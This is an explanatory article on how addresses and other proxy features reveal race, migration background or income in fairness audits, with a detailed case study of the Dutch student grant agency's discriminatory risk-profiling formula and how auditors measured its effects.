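# Neighbourhood, address and other proxy features in fairness audits

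## What is a proxy feature, and what does a fairness audit test?

A proxy feature is information about a person that helps predict a protected attribute, such as race or sex, without being one itself. A postcode is the standard example. Lenders, insurers and public agencies use such features in statistical models that help decide who gets a loan or whose file an inspector opens. In a city where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, a model with no record of anyone's race can still produce different results for different races, because the postcode provides much of the same information. A fairness audit checks a model, or the decisions it has produced, for differences between groups.

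Protected attributes are characteristics on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, and the list varies with the place and the kind of decision. Two US statutes, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, both cover race, colour, national origin, religion and sex. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that only the credit statute covers age and the receipt of public assistance. Only the housing statute covers disability. Socioeconomic status, meaning a person's position by income, wealth, education and occupation, is protected less consistently. *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fairness and location, lists 15 US states that protect a tenant's source of income in housing.

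A single feature can reveal a protected attribute, and so can several features combined. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) mentions the name on a résumé, which often reveals gender, and browsing history, which can reveal an attribute even if no single page visit reveals much. This is why researchers put little trust in "fairness through unawareness", which relies solely on leaving the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) uses the term "redundant encoding" for the underlying problem, which is that the other features also contain the attribute and can affect the outcome through it without anyone noticing.

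### Why an address is informative

Addresses stood in for race long before lending decisions were automated. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines redlining as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for it. The Federal Housing Administration, a US agency that insured mortgages, redlined from when it began operating in 1934. Its staff believed that no loan could be economically sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might later live, because property values might fall over the 15 to 20 years of the loan. The agency's 1938 manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants restricting who could occupy a property. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

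Those officials knew the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods and acted on it. A model can produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the outcome a model predicts differs between groups in the historical data, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that difference. Neighbourhood is one of the inputs through which it can do so.

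How well an address works as a proxy depends on residential segregation. Demographers often measure this with the index of dissimilarity, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage of one group that would have to move for both groups to have the same distribution across neighbourhoods. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) reports that the index between Black and white residents of US metropolitan areas averaged 55 in 2020, down from 79 in the 1960s and 1970s. It varied considerably between areas and was still 75 in Milwaukee. Logan and Stults also report that the typical Black resident lives in a neighbourhood that is 41% Black, while the typical white resident lives in one that is 9% Black.

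European figures usually concern migration background. In *Immigrant Residential Segregation in Europe*, Rüttenauer, Dederichs and Kretschmer (2025) used the 2021/22 census to measure how segregated immigrants are from natives in 717 urban areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, Brussels scores 0.41, Amsterdam 0.31, London 0.30 and Rome 0.15. Their index compares the surroundings of each resident within one kilometre, so these scores are not directly comparable with the American figures. Much of this segregation is between city centres and suburbs. The core city of Brussels, without its commuting zone, scores only 0.15. An address would therefore probably reveal much more about migration background in a model used across the whole Brussels urban area than in one used only in the core city.

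Location can also be a proxy for protected attributes other than race and migration background. Saxena and colleagues stress that it correlates with several protected attributes at once, while model builders tend to treat it as a neutral, technical field.

### A city with two districts

In an invented city, 1,000 people apply for a benefit such as a loan. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B and lives in the North or the South district.

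| District | Group A | Group B | Total | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 180 | 70 | 250 | 72% |
| South | 120 | 630 | 750 | 16% |
| City | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

North holds 60% of group A and 10% of group B; South holds the other 40% and 90%. The index of dissimilarity is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.10| + |0.40 − 0.90|) = 0.50

On a scale from 0 to 100 that is 50, so the city is slightly less segregated than the American average. This means that 150 of the 300 members of A would have to move from North to South for the two groups to have the same distribution.

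### Capacity and use

People use the word "proxy" both for an association in the data and for something a model does. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) illustrates the first meaning with the claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending, and the second with the claim that a credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first property, proxy capacity, is how well the protected attribute can be recovered from a feature or set of features. The second, proxy use, is the influence that a feature with this capacity has on the model's output.

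Features vary in their capacity to predict group membership. In the invented city, someone who knows only each applicant's district and guesses A for North and B for South will guess correctly for 810 of the 1,000 applicants. Guessing B every time would be correct for 700. Knowing the district therefore helps, but it falls well short of revealing everyone's group.

A feature's capacity as a proxy also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with a protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta, and considers a hiring tool that its maker markets worldwide but that employers use mostly in Atlanta. No one can determine whether the feature has "enough" capacity until someone picks the population. The capacity also depends on the other inputs. For example, the language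 a person speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better once the country is known.

An input can contain information about group membership that a model doesn't use. Weerts and colleagues give the example of face images. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them accurately, but not every facial recognition system built on those images necessarily uses this information to the disadvantage of a racial group. This is easier to check in a linear regression, where each input has a coefficient. Suppose a loan model in the invented city receives the district but gives it a coefficient of zero. The district still reveals just as much about group membership, but changing an applicant's recorded district from North to South doesn't change the score.

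Even when a feature's coefficient is near zero, people can disagree about whether the model uses that feature. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model in which an applicant's degree subject has a negligible coefficient and years of programming experience a large one. Studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied a different subject would have had different experience and a different score. On some causal definitions, the model therefore uses degree subject through its effect on experience.

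*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reverse case, influence without capacity, in a set of bank examples. One of the bank's inputs is how much interest a customer has expressed in a loan. This input affects who receives an offer, but in the example it is independent of race and so doesn't help predict it, which means its influence is not proxy use. The bank uses the input to hide its preference for lending to residents of mainly white zip codes, by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan, who will mostly decline. This removes the association between race and offers, but the model still sorts customers by zip code, which has both capacity and use.

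### What an auditor does

An organisation can audit its own model, or a third party can audit it with or without the organisation's consent. Most audits are internal and often never become public, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Some laws now require independent audits. New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act has required them yearly since 2024 for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users. The EU AI Act relies mainly on the makers and users of high-risk systems to regulate themselves. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which summarises these rules, adds that auditors often struggle to get data and that people disagree over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

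An audit may use records of past decisions provided by the organisation, or a model's answers to the auditor's test cases. If the organisation refuses to cooperate, the people affected can sometimes supply the data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an external audit of Uber's pay and pricing, describes the right of individuals in the UK and the EU to demand their own records.

Auditors do not necessarily need to see inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers for which they knew the gap between two groups, then had simulated auditors estimate that gap with varying resources. More test queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. The experiment recorded each artificial person's group membership, which many real auditors do not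 have.

The result of an audit is usually a single number. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the standard practice as choosing a metric, computing it on a test set, and comparing it with a fixed threshold such as the "four-fifths rule". Under that rule, an audit flags a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. If the lender in the invented city approves 350 of the 700 members of B, or 50%, it must approve at least 40% of A, or 120 people, to avoid a flag.

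Ferrara objects that such a number looks more precise than it is, especially for small groups. In the city, an approval rate near one half has a standard error of about six percentage points for the 70 members of B in North and about two points for the 630 in South. An auditor who breaks the results down by district could easily mistake noise for discrimination, or miss a real difference.

### The tests

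Write G for a person's group and Ŷ = 1 for the decision in question, such as approval. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means that the decision is equally frequent in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

If the lender approves 40% of all applicants, parity requires 120 approvals in group A and 280 in group B, regardless of the applicants' other characteristics.

Many people find this too crude, since the groups may differ in ways that ought to count. Conditional statistical parity therefore compares only people who share the same value of some factor L that the auditor accepts as legitimate:

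P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, L = l) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, L = l), for every value l that occurs in both groups

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, illustrate the condition with pretrial detention in US courts, where it would require equal detention rates for Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions. In their view, the condition eases two weaknesses of simply forbidding an algorithm to use race: legitimate factors uncorrelated with race are hard to find, and a ban does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. The mathematical definition does not specify which factors belong in L, and *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) explicitly leaves that choice to the user. For an auditor in the invented city, the difficult choice is whether to include district, because treating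 it as legitimate removes every difference between North and South from the comparison.

Counterfactual fairness means that the decision about an individual applicant would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different, with everything the attribute causes changed accordingly. The test therefore has to change more than the entry in the "group" column. For example, an applicant from North might have grown up in South if she had belonged to group B. Accounting for this requires a theory of how group membership affects where people live, which no table of decisions can supply.

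### Two ways in for the address

An address can enter an audit in two ways. It can be an input to the model under test, where the concern is that decisions vary with it, or the auditor can use it to infer which group each person belongs to. US lenders that issue credit cards and car loans must show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask applicants for their race. Chen and colleagues explain that regulators have instead estimated race from surname and address. The result is an imputed group label, a guess used in place of the missing record.

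An auditor in the invented city who knew only people's districts might label everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B. That would put 70 members of B and 120 members of A in the wrong group. If the lender's model also favours one district, these errors are not random, because the mislabelled people live in the district typical of the other group and so may also get loan decisions typical of that group.

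## How did distance from the parental home disadvantage Dutch students with a migration background?

Students in the Netherlands receive a larger grant if they have moved out of their parents' home. In 2024 a university student living away received €274.90 a month, compared with €110.30 for one living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays these grants, used a formula to help decide whose living arrangements to check. The formula gave more points to students who lived close to their parents. Students with a non-European migration background tended to live closer to their parents after moving out, so DUO marked them as high risk more often, even though the formula did not use origin as an input.

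Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) explains that since December 2011 DUO has only had to make it plausible that a student does not live at the registered address. It could then reclaim the extra grant and fine the student up to half that amount for a first offence. Inspectors made about 24,000 visits between 2012 and 2022. They came unannounced and could question the neighbours if nobody was home.

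### The score

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula as:

score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for vocational levels 1–2, 1.1 for vocational levels 3–4, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ comes from a table of age and distance. It ranges from 5 points for students aged 25 and over who live more than 50 km from their parents to 120 points for those under 19 who share their parents' postcode but have a different house number. R₃ is a correction of up to 30 points for some students aged 21 and over, based on their registration history. DUO used the postcodes of the student and the parents to calculate the distance.

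The result lies between 0 and 180. DUO divided it into very high risk (80 and above), high (60–79), medium (40–59), low (20–39) and very low (1–19), and counted the top two categories as "high risk". Students whose parents' address DUO did not know scored 0 and went into a sixth category, "unknown". For a student aged 19 or 20 with no correction, the scores include these:

| Distance from parents | Vocational levels 1–2 | University |
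|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 132 | 88 |
| 1–2 km | 102 | 68 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 52 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 20 |
| Over 50 km | 24 | 16 |

At this age, distance from the parental home can change the score by a factor of 5.5, while education can change it by a factor of 1.5 at most. So a university student living 1–2 km from the parental home counts as high risk, while a vocational student living 20 km away counts as low risk.

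According to Amnesty, DUO reasoned that younger students and those in "lower" education less often live away from home, and that students registered near their parents are more likely to actually be living with them. Amnesty objects that a group's tendency to live at home does not show how often its members claim the grant falsely. Many 18-year-olds live with their parents and report this truthfully. The officials who designed the profile collected possible criteria at a workshop in March 2010, tried them on 80 addresses and adjusted them based on experience. Outside researchers later found no document that justified the weights or showed that the criteria had any causal link with misuse.

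### Selection by hand

Caseworkers went through a list for each region in order of score, looked up further information and chose whom to visit. They gave priority to students who were registered with relatives, who had a long journey to their place of study, or whose address had many residents for its floor area. They passed over students who were married or who lived alone, in student housing or in care institutions. Living close to one's parents raised the score and was also a reason for caseworkers to choose a student, so distance could count against the same student twice.

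### How the auditors learned the students' origin

DUO had no records of students' origins. The first evidence came from journalists, who reported in June 2023 that lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes over the grant, 367 of whom had a migration background. This was a strong signal, but students who hire a lawyer are not representative of all those whom DUO checked. The education ministry then hired the consultancy PwC, which used the make-up of each student's neighbourhood as a proxy for the student's own background. PwC found that students from neighbourhoods with many migrant residents were more likely to receive a visit.

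The foundation Algorithm Audit, working for DUO, obtained better data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. DUO gave the office data on the students and how it had handled them. The office returned only counts by origin, for 1,401 groups such as "university students aged 19–20" or "high risk and selected for a check". It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors therefore never saw any individual student's origin.

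This is enough for a test of statistical parity, which needs only the number of people from each group at each stage. The data covered every recipient on the reference date, so there was no sampling error. The method does depend on the statistics office's categories, under which a student has a non-European background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Students whose grandparents were the migrants count as being of Dutch origin, so the figures cannot be used to measure how DUO's checks affected them as a group.

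### The disparity at each stage

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing Prejudice") follows recipients as of 1 February 2014 through the process. The last column compares the chance of reaching each stage with that of students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Students | Share with non-European background | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% | |
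| Marked high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, no violation found | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 times |
| Violation recorded | 1,240 | 86.3% | not reported |

To explain the first disparity, Algorithm Audit examined how well each feature served as a proxy for migration background. Students with a non-European background made up 42% to 44% of those living within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% of those living more than 50 km away. They made up 63% of students at vocational levels 1–2 and 13% at university. Age worked in the opposite direction, since the oldest students received fewer points and more often had a non-European background, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two features.

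Distance and type of education also gave overlapping information about students' origin. Among students at vocational levels 1–2, 57.5% of those living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, compared with 53.5% of those living far away. Distance therefore adds little information about origin among these students. It adds considerably more in the other types of education.

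Manual selection by caseworkers widened the gap. Algorithm Audit compared students within the same broad risk band, which amounts to a test of conditional statistical parity with the band as the legitimate factor. Among high-risk students, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin, compared with 1.8 times among low-risk students. Differences in score could explain some of the larger disparity, since caseworkers started with the highest scores and the high-risk band runs from 60 to 180. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the very high category but 73.9% of the high-risk students whom caseworkers selected.

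Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and it did not investigate how the disparity arose at this stage. It mentions the work instructions, such as the rule against visiting student housing, as a possible cause.

Among students with a risk score in 2019, 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else. Across all recipients, however, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely to be marked high risk as students of Dutch origin. This overall ratio hides the gap because, by 2019, most recipients were vocational students, and many migrants were in the "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents. Algorithm Audit's counts imply that about two in five recipients with a non-European background had no score. Caseworkers still selected students with a non-European background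 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

### Why the recorded violations are hard to interpret

In the last row of the table, 86.3% of recorded violations involve students with a non-European background. This figure does not by itself justify the profile, because inspectors can only find violations among the students they investigate.

Suppose 4% of people in each district of the invented city claim a benefit wrongly, regardless of group. That makes 10 people in North and 30 in South. Inspectors visit everyone in North and one in ten people in South, and find 10 violations in North and about 3 in South. North then accounts for 77% of recorded violations but only 25% of actual ones. Because North is mostly group A, that group accounts for about 59% of recorded violations, although it makes up 30% of the population and commits 30% of the violations. Officials who relied on these records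 would conclude that they should keep inspecting North.

Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect and considers it the main reason for the large number of violations recorded among students with a non-European background. But extra visits alone do not raise the share of visits that uncover something. In the invented city, that share is 4% in both districts. At DUO, the 2014 counts imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background led to a recorded violation, compared with about 17% of visits to other students.

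Over-inspection alone cannot produce that difference. Misuse may have been more common in one group, caseworkers may have selected students from the two groups for different reasons, or inspectors and DUO may have judged the groups differently. Algorithm Audit could not separate these explanations. DUO had also checked some students at random, which avoids selection bias, but too few to compare the groups.

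A violation could also be recorded without strong proof of misuse. Amnesty describes Mohammed Elazizi, who had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He was combining his studies with a full-time internship and work as a taxi driver, and inspectors missed him on four daytime visits. Three neighbours told them they had never seen "a student" there. A court let DUO withdraw his grant because DUO's account was plausible. In a separate case, the court rejected the fine, which required stronger proof. The first decision alone would be enough for his case to count as misuse in a dataset.

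In 2014, 85.2% of the students who objected to DUO's decisions had a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. That is reassuring about the objection stage, but it doesn't show whether the original findings were equally reliable for each group.

### Looking for the disadvantaged group without data on origin

Few auditors can ask a statistics office for 1,401 custom counts. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work at Algorithm Audit, therefore tested whether clustering could have pointed to the problem without such counts. Clustering sorts records into groups with similar features, and their method also searches for groups that a model treats differently.

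They used the 2014 data and removed the 34,050 students with an unknown risk, which left 214,599. Each student's record contained the type of education, age band and distance band, plus whether DUO had marked the student as high risk. The researchers set aside 20% of the records for testing and ran the following procedure on the rest:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the high-risk mark varies most, meaning the one where the marked share is closest to half.
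3. Split it in two by grouping students whose education, age and distance bands match most closely.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough, then return to step 2 with a cluster not yet tried.

From four options ranging from 5,000 to 30,000 students, the researchers chose the minimum cluster size that gave the most clearly separated clusters. They then assigned the students they had set aside to the nearest cluster and tested whether each cluster's high-risk rate differed from that of all other students. Testing on separate data is important because the procedure searches for differences and would find some by chance even in a fair process. All three differences were statistically significant.

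They brought in the figures from Statistics Netherlands only after forming the clusters. Every combination of education, age and distance falls into one cluster, so they could estimate each cluster's share of students with a non-European background by averaging the known shares for its combinations.

| Cluster | Students | Marked high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
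| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | At university, far from parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | In higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | In vocational education, closer to parents |

The ranking by risk matches the ranking by origin, and the 2019 data gave a similar result with two clusters. An auditor without data on origin would at least have known which students to ask about.

But the method found less than the table might suggest. The clustering used the same three features as DUO's formula, so it largely reproduced which combinations earn many points, and anyone with the formula could have worked that out directly. The link between those combinations and migration background came from Statistics Netherlands data, which the method is meant to work without.

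A cluster is also a poor substitute for the group. By these estimates, cluster 3 contains only about a third of the scored students with a non-European background, and most of its members do not have one. The clusters depend on the settings too. In an earlier run with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, Algorithm Audit found a top cluster that contained only students at vocational levels 3–4, leaving out levels 1–2, where the share with a non-European background was highest.

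The researchers measured which students were marked high risk but could not test whether the marks were correct, because checked outcomes existed for only 3,179 students, whom caseworkers had selected through the process under audit. (Algorithm Audit reports a total of 2,810, but its figures for the separate risk categories add up to 3,180.) Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts and agree that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

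### Did the profile also discriminate by socioeconomic status?

Amnesty objects to how DUO scored vocational students, and this argument does not rely on migration background. Dutch schools sort children into tracks at about age 12, and the track strongly affects later income. In 2023 people with a vocational qualification at levels 2–4 earned €48,200 on average, compared with €66,500 for those with a higher professional or university degree. Amnesty therefore regards vocational students as a social group protected by international human rights law. DUO gave them more points explicitly because of their education, and Amnesty considers the implied suspicion stigmatising for a group already at a disadvantage. Socioeconomic status is usually defined to include education, and on that definition DUO's education feature measured part of it directly.

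Amnesty also argues that housing was a proxy in the manual selection. Students who lived alone were exempt from visits, while those at crowded addresses were more likely to be selected for one, and students with poorer parents are less able to afford a place of their own. The argument is plausible, but Amnesty gives no visit rates by parental income, and the counts from Statistics Netherlands cover only origin.

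The legal basis for challenging discrimination by socioeconomic status or education is also less secure than for race. The Dutch Equal Treatment Act lists neither ground, but the constitution's list is open, and the education minister said in 2022 that it covers educational level. The government has not acknowledged discrimination on these grounds, though the ministry told Amnesty that its apology extended to every group with a disproportionate chance of a visit, including vocational students.

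### Justification, apology and what came next

A rule that disadvantages an ethnic group can be lawful if it has an objective justification. The ministry's best evidence for one was the profile's success rate. Checks based on the profile found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, while random samples in 2014 and 2017 found it in just under 4%. The ministry concluded that the profile was roughly ten times as effective as random selection.

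Amnesty replies that most of the selected students had still done nothing wrong, that the low burden of proof probably inflated the figures, and that DUO never weighed the harm or examined alternatives. The comparison also covers the whole process, including the caseworkers' research, so it cannot show that distance or education was useful. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in November 2024 that DUO had used all three criteria without objective justification and that the algorithm was discriminatory.

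The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before the Statistics Netherlands figures were available. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that when the figures arrived in May, education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf wrote to parliament that the bias seemed "even more pronounced" than expected. In November the ministry announced that it would reverse all decisions based on the profile since 2012 and repay the students. Holstege and colleagues put the compensation plan at €61 million.

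Amnesty found at least 11 cases between 2013 and 2023 in which DUO had told a district court about the profile, but no sign that the judges investigated possible discrimination. Some judges described the criteria as objective without having the full list. In October 2024, however, a district court drew on Algorithm Audit's research and annulled DUO's decision to withdraw a student's grant, because a discriminatory profile had led to the check. The student had received a high score because she was young, lived near her parent and attended vocational level 1–2.

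DUO switched to random checks in 2023, but the ministry considered them ineffective because they found misuse in only 0.54% of cases. This rate is not fully comparable with earlier ones because students could now submit more information after a visit. DUO is building a new detection system, and education minister Rianne Letschert has promised an independent review before it is used, as Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reported in 2026.

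The commission in that headline, which the government set up after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits, advises against such systems altogether. It recommends that public bodies check people at random or check everyone. If they insist on profiling, they should first show that it is necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects. In 2024 Amnesty International was still willing to allow risk profiling in social protection under strict conditions, but its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban in social security, law enforcement and migration.

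## How much does an address reveal about a person's income, class or race?

In the invented city, 30% of applicants belong to group A. An auditor who learns that an applicant lives in North can update that figure with Bayes' rule, which combines how common a group is with how typical the evidence is of its members. North holds 60% of group A and 10% of group B, so:

P(A | North) = (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

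The same calculation for South gives 16%. Knowing the address more than doubles the probability that someone in North belongs to group A and roughly halves it for someone in South. Guessing a person's group from their address would still often be wrong, because 28% of applicants in North belong to group B and 40% of group A live in South.

The result depends on who is in the data. Census figures describe residents, but loan applicants may be a different mix. If half of the 180 members of A in North had applied, A would make up 90 of 160 applicants there, or 56%. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, faced this problem with the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina whose race they did not know. They therefore used the racial make-up of each ZIP code's mortgage applicants as well as that of its residents.

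### How area deprivation indices work

Income and class are matters of degree, and few organisations record them. Researchers instead often rely on an area deprivation index, which ranks neighbourhoods by how disadvantaged their residents are. For example, *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes an audit of a model that predicts hospital admissions at the University of California, Davis. The auditors defined patients' social vulnerability by where they lived.

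England's official index covers 33,755 areas with an average of 1,500 residents, or 650 households. According to *English indices of deprivation 2025* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2025), it has seven parts, called domains. Income and employment each have a weight of 22.5%, and education and health 13.5% each. Crime, barriers to housing and services, and the living environment have 9.3% each. *ID 2025 Technical Report* (2025) sets out the main steps:

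1. Statisticians choose indicators for each domain, such as benefit claims, exam results and air quality. The 2025 index has 55.
2. They use "shrinkage estimation" to make the figures for small areas more reliable. This pulls an extreme figure based on few people towards the figure for a larger area.
3. They combine the indicators into a score for each domain and rank the areas by it.
4. They convert the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100 on which the most deprived tenth of areas fill the upper half.
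5. They add up the weighted domains and rank the areas again.

Step 4 gives extra weight to extreme deprivation. Income and employment count equally, so an area that is the most deprived in England on income and the least deprived on employment gets the same combined score for the two as an area that only just falls into the most deprived tenth on both.

*ID 2025 Research Report* (2025) explains that an income score of 0.38 means that 38% of residents are income deprived, which broadly means they depend on means-tested benefits. The overall index has no such direct meaning. More than a quarter of its weight goes to crime, housing and services, and the living environment, so a well-paid resident of a noisy area with many burglaries shares the area's poor rank. The ministry warns that the index cannot identify deprived people. The index also does not measure affluence, so the least deprived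 area is not necessarily the richest.

The best-known American equivalent is the Area Deprivation Index (ADI). *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* (2026) traces it to 2003, when Singh combined 17 socioeconomic indicators from the 1990 census. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* (2023) found a correlation of only 0.51 between the ADI and another index, the Social Vulnerability Index, across US census tracts (small statistical areas). The two indices ranked only 44% of tracts within one decile of each other. High rents and home values in otherwise deprived parts of cities caused some of the disagreement. An auditor's choice of index can therefore decide whether a poor tenant in an expensive city counts as disadvantaged.

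### Area measures compared with people's own circumstances

British universities make lower offers to some applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds, but they often know applicants' postcodes and not their family income. In *Measuring Disadvantage*, Jerrim (2021) tested how well stand-ins for family income work, using 7,439 children in England whose parents had reported their income six times before the child turned 15. He counted children in the bottom fifth by long-run family income as low-income, and for each measure he chose the cut-off that produced the fewest errors.

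| Measure | What it describes | Correlation with long-run income | Low-income children missed | Other children wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in a single year | The family | 0.81 | 14% | 21% |
| Free school meals | The child | 0.44 | 26% | 20% |
| ACORN, a commercial classification | About 15 households | 0.54 | 24% | 31% |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation | About 650 households | 0.48 | 27% | 30% |
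| POLAR, based on university entry rates | A larger area | 0.38 | 39% | 48% |

Eligibility for free school meals correlates modestly with income because it doesn't distinguish middle-income families from rich ones, but it identifies poor families better than any area measure does.

Of 1,000 children, 200 come from low-income families. At these error rates, the deprivation index flags 146 of them, but it also flags about 240 of the other 800. So roughly three in five of the flagged children do not come from a low-income family.

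The errors also affect some groups more than others. Among children with the same deprivation ranking, those from ethnic minorities, single-parent families and rented homes are more likely to be poor than their ranking suggests. Saxena and colleagues cite American research showing that Black families earning at least $100,000 tend to live in areas as disadvantaged as those of white families earning $30,000 or less. An area measure would therefore mistake many prosperous Black families for poor ones.

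An area measure can estimate a group's average results fairly well even when it misclassifies many of the group's members. Jerrim found that 37% of children in the most deprived fifth of areas reached a standard benchmark in their exams at 16, close to the 34% among children from low-income families.

The largest comparison comes from public health. *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures* (Moss, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used 2008 survey data on about 3.5 million US adults. For each characteristic, it split census tracts at the national median. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

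| Characteristic | All adults | In tracts above the median for it | In other tracts | Correlation, tract | Correlation, county |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income above the median | 47% | 59% | 35% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| College degree | 26% | 36% | 17% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Household in poverty | 10% | 14% | 6% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Blue-collar job | 37% | 40% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Born abroad | 13% | 22% | 5% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

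Guessing from people's census tract whether their income is above or below the median gives the wrong answer for 38% of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Tract is an even weaker predictor of whether someone has a blue-collar job. Both results somewhat understate what an address reveals, because a tract just above the median counts the same as a very rich one.

Race is easier to infer, at least in the United States. In Logan and Stults's figures, the typical Black resident's neighbourhood has a Black share 32 percentage points higher than the typical white resident's. In the invented city, the average member of A lives in a district that is 50% A, while the average member of B lives in one that is 22% A, a gap of 28 points. The correlation between district and group is 0.53. If the city is a fair guide, American neighbourhoods reveal much more about whether someone is Black or white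 than about whether their income is above the median.

European results on deprivation are similar, though researchers judge them differently. *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices* (2017) compared seven French indices with the circumstances of 10,000 people. The indices had an area under the curve close to 0.7, which means that a randomly chosen deprived person had about a 70% chance of living in a worse-ranked area than a randomly chosen person who was not deprived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and district scores 0.75 for group membership in the invented city. The French researchers considered the indices quite good proxies, and better for income than for education or occupation. The Slovenian study *Estimation of the Ecological Fallacy in the Geographical Analysis* (2019) calculated an index for five sizes of area, from polling-station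 catchments to whole regions, and concluded that none separated deprived from affluent people well.

An area measure can also hide a disparity. In the data of Moss and colleagues, the odds of dying within seven years were 0.32 times as high for people with above-median household incomes as for other people. When the researchers compared richer and poorer tracts instead, the ratio was 0.78, much closer to 1, which would mean no difference. An audit that sorts people by neighbourhood could likewise find a small gap even when the gap between rich and poor individuals is large.

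### The ecological fallacy

Inferring a person's traits from the average of their area is called the ecological fallacy. The simplest version is to treat an applicant from North as a member of group A because most people in North are. A less obvious version is to assume that a pattern across areas also holds between groups of people.

Suppose average incomes in the invented city are as follows:

| District | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
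|---|---|---|---|
| North | €28,000 | €14,000 | €24,080 |
| South | €45,000 | €34,000 | €35,760 |
| City | €34,800 | €32,000 | €32,840 |

Group A earns more than group B in both districts and in the city as a whole. An auditor with only the district averages would probably conclude the opposite, because North, the district with the higher share of A, is much poorer. North is poor partly because the few members of B who live there are very poor.

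In a 1980 US case that Sandy and colleagues cite, a credit applicant sued the oil company Amoco, whose scoring system gave some Atlanta ZIP codes a low rating. The applicant presented a chart plotting the acceptance rate in those ZIP codes against their percentage of non-white residents. The court held that this did not establish even an initial case of discrimination.

### From the neighbourhood to the dwelling

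An address also identifies a particular home. The HOUSES index uses American property tax records to estimate a household's socioeconomic status. It standardises the home's value, floor area, number of bedrooms and number of bathrooms, then adds them up. Because each home is scored separately, two families on the same street can have very different scores.

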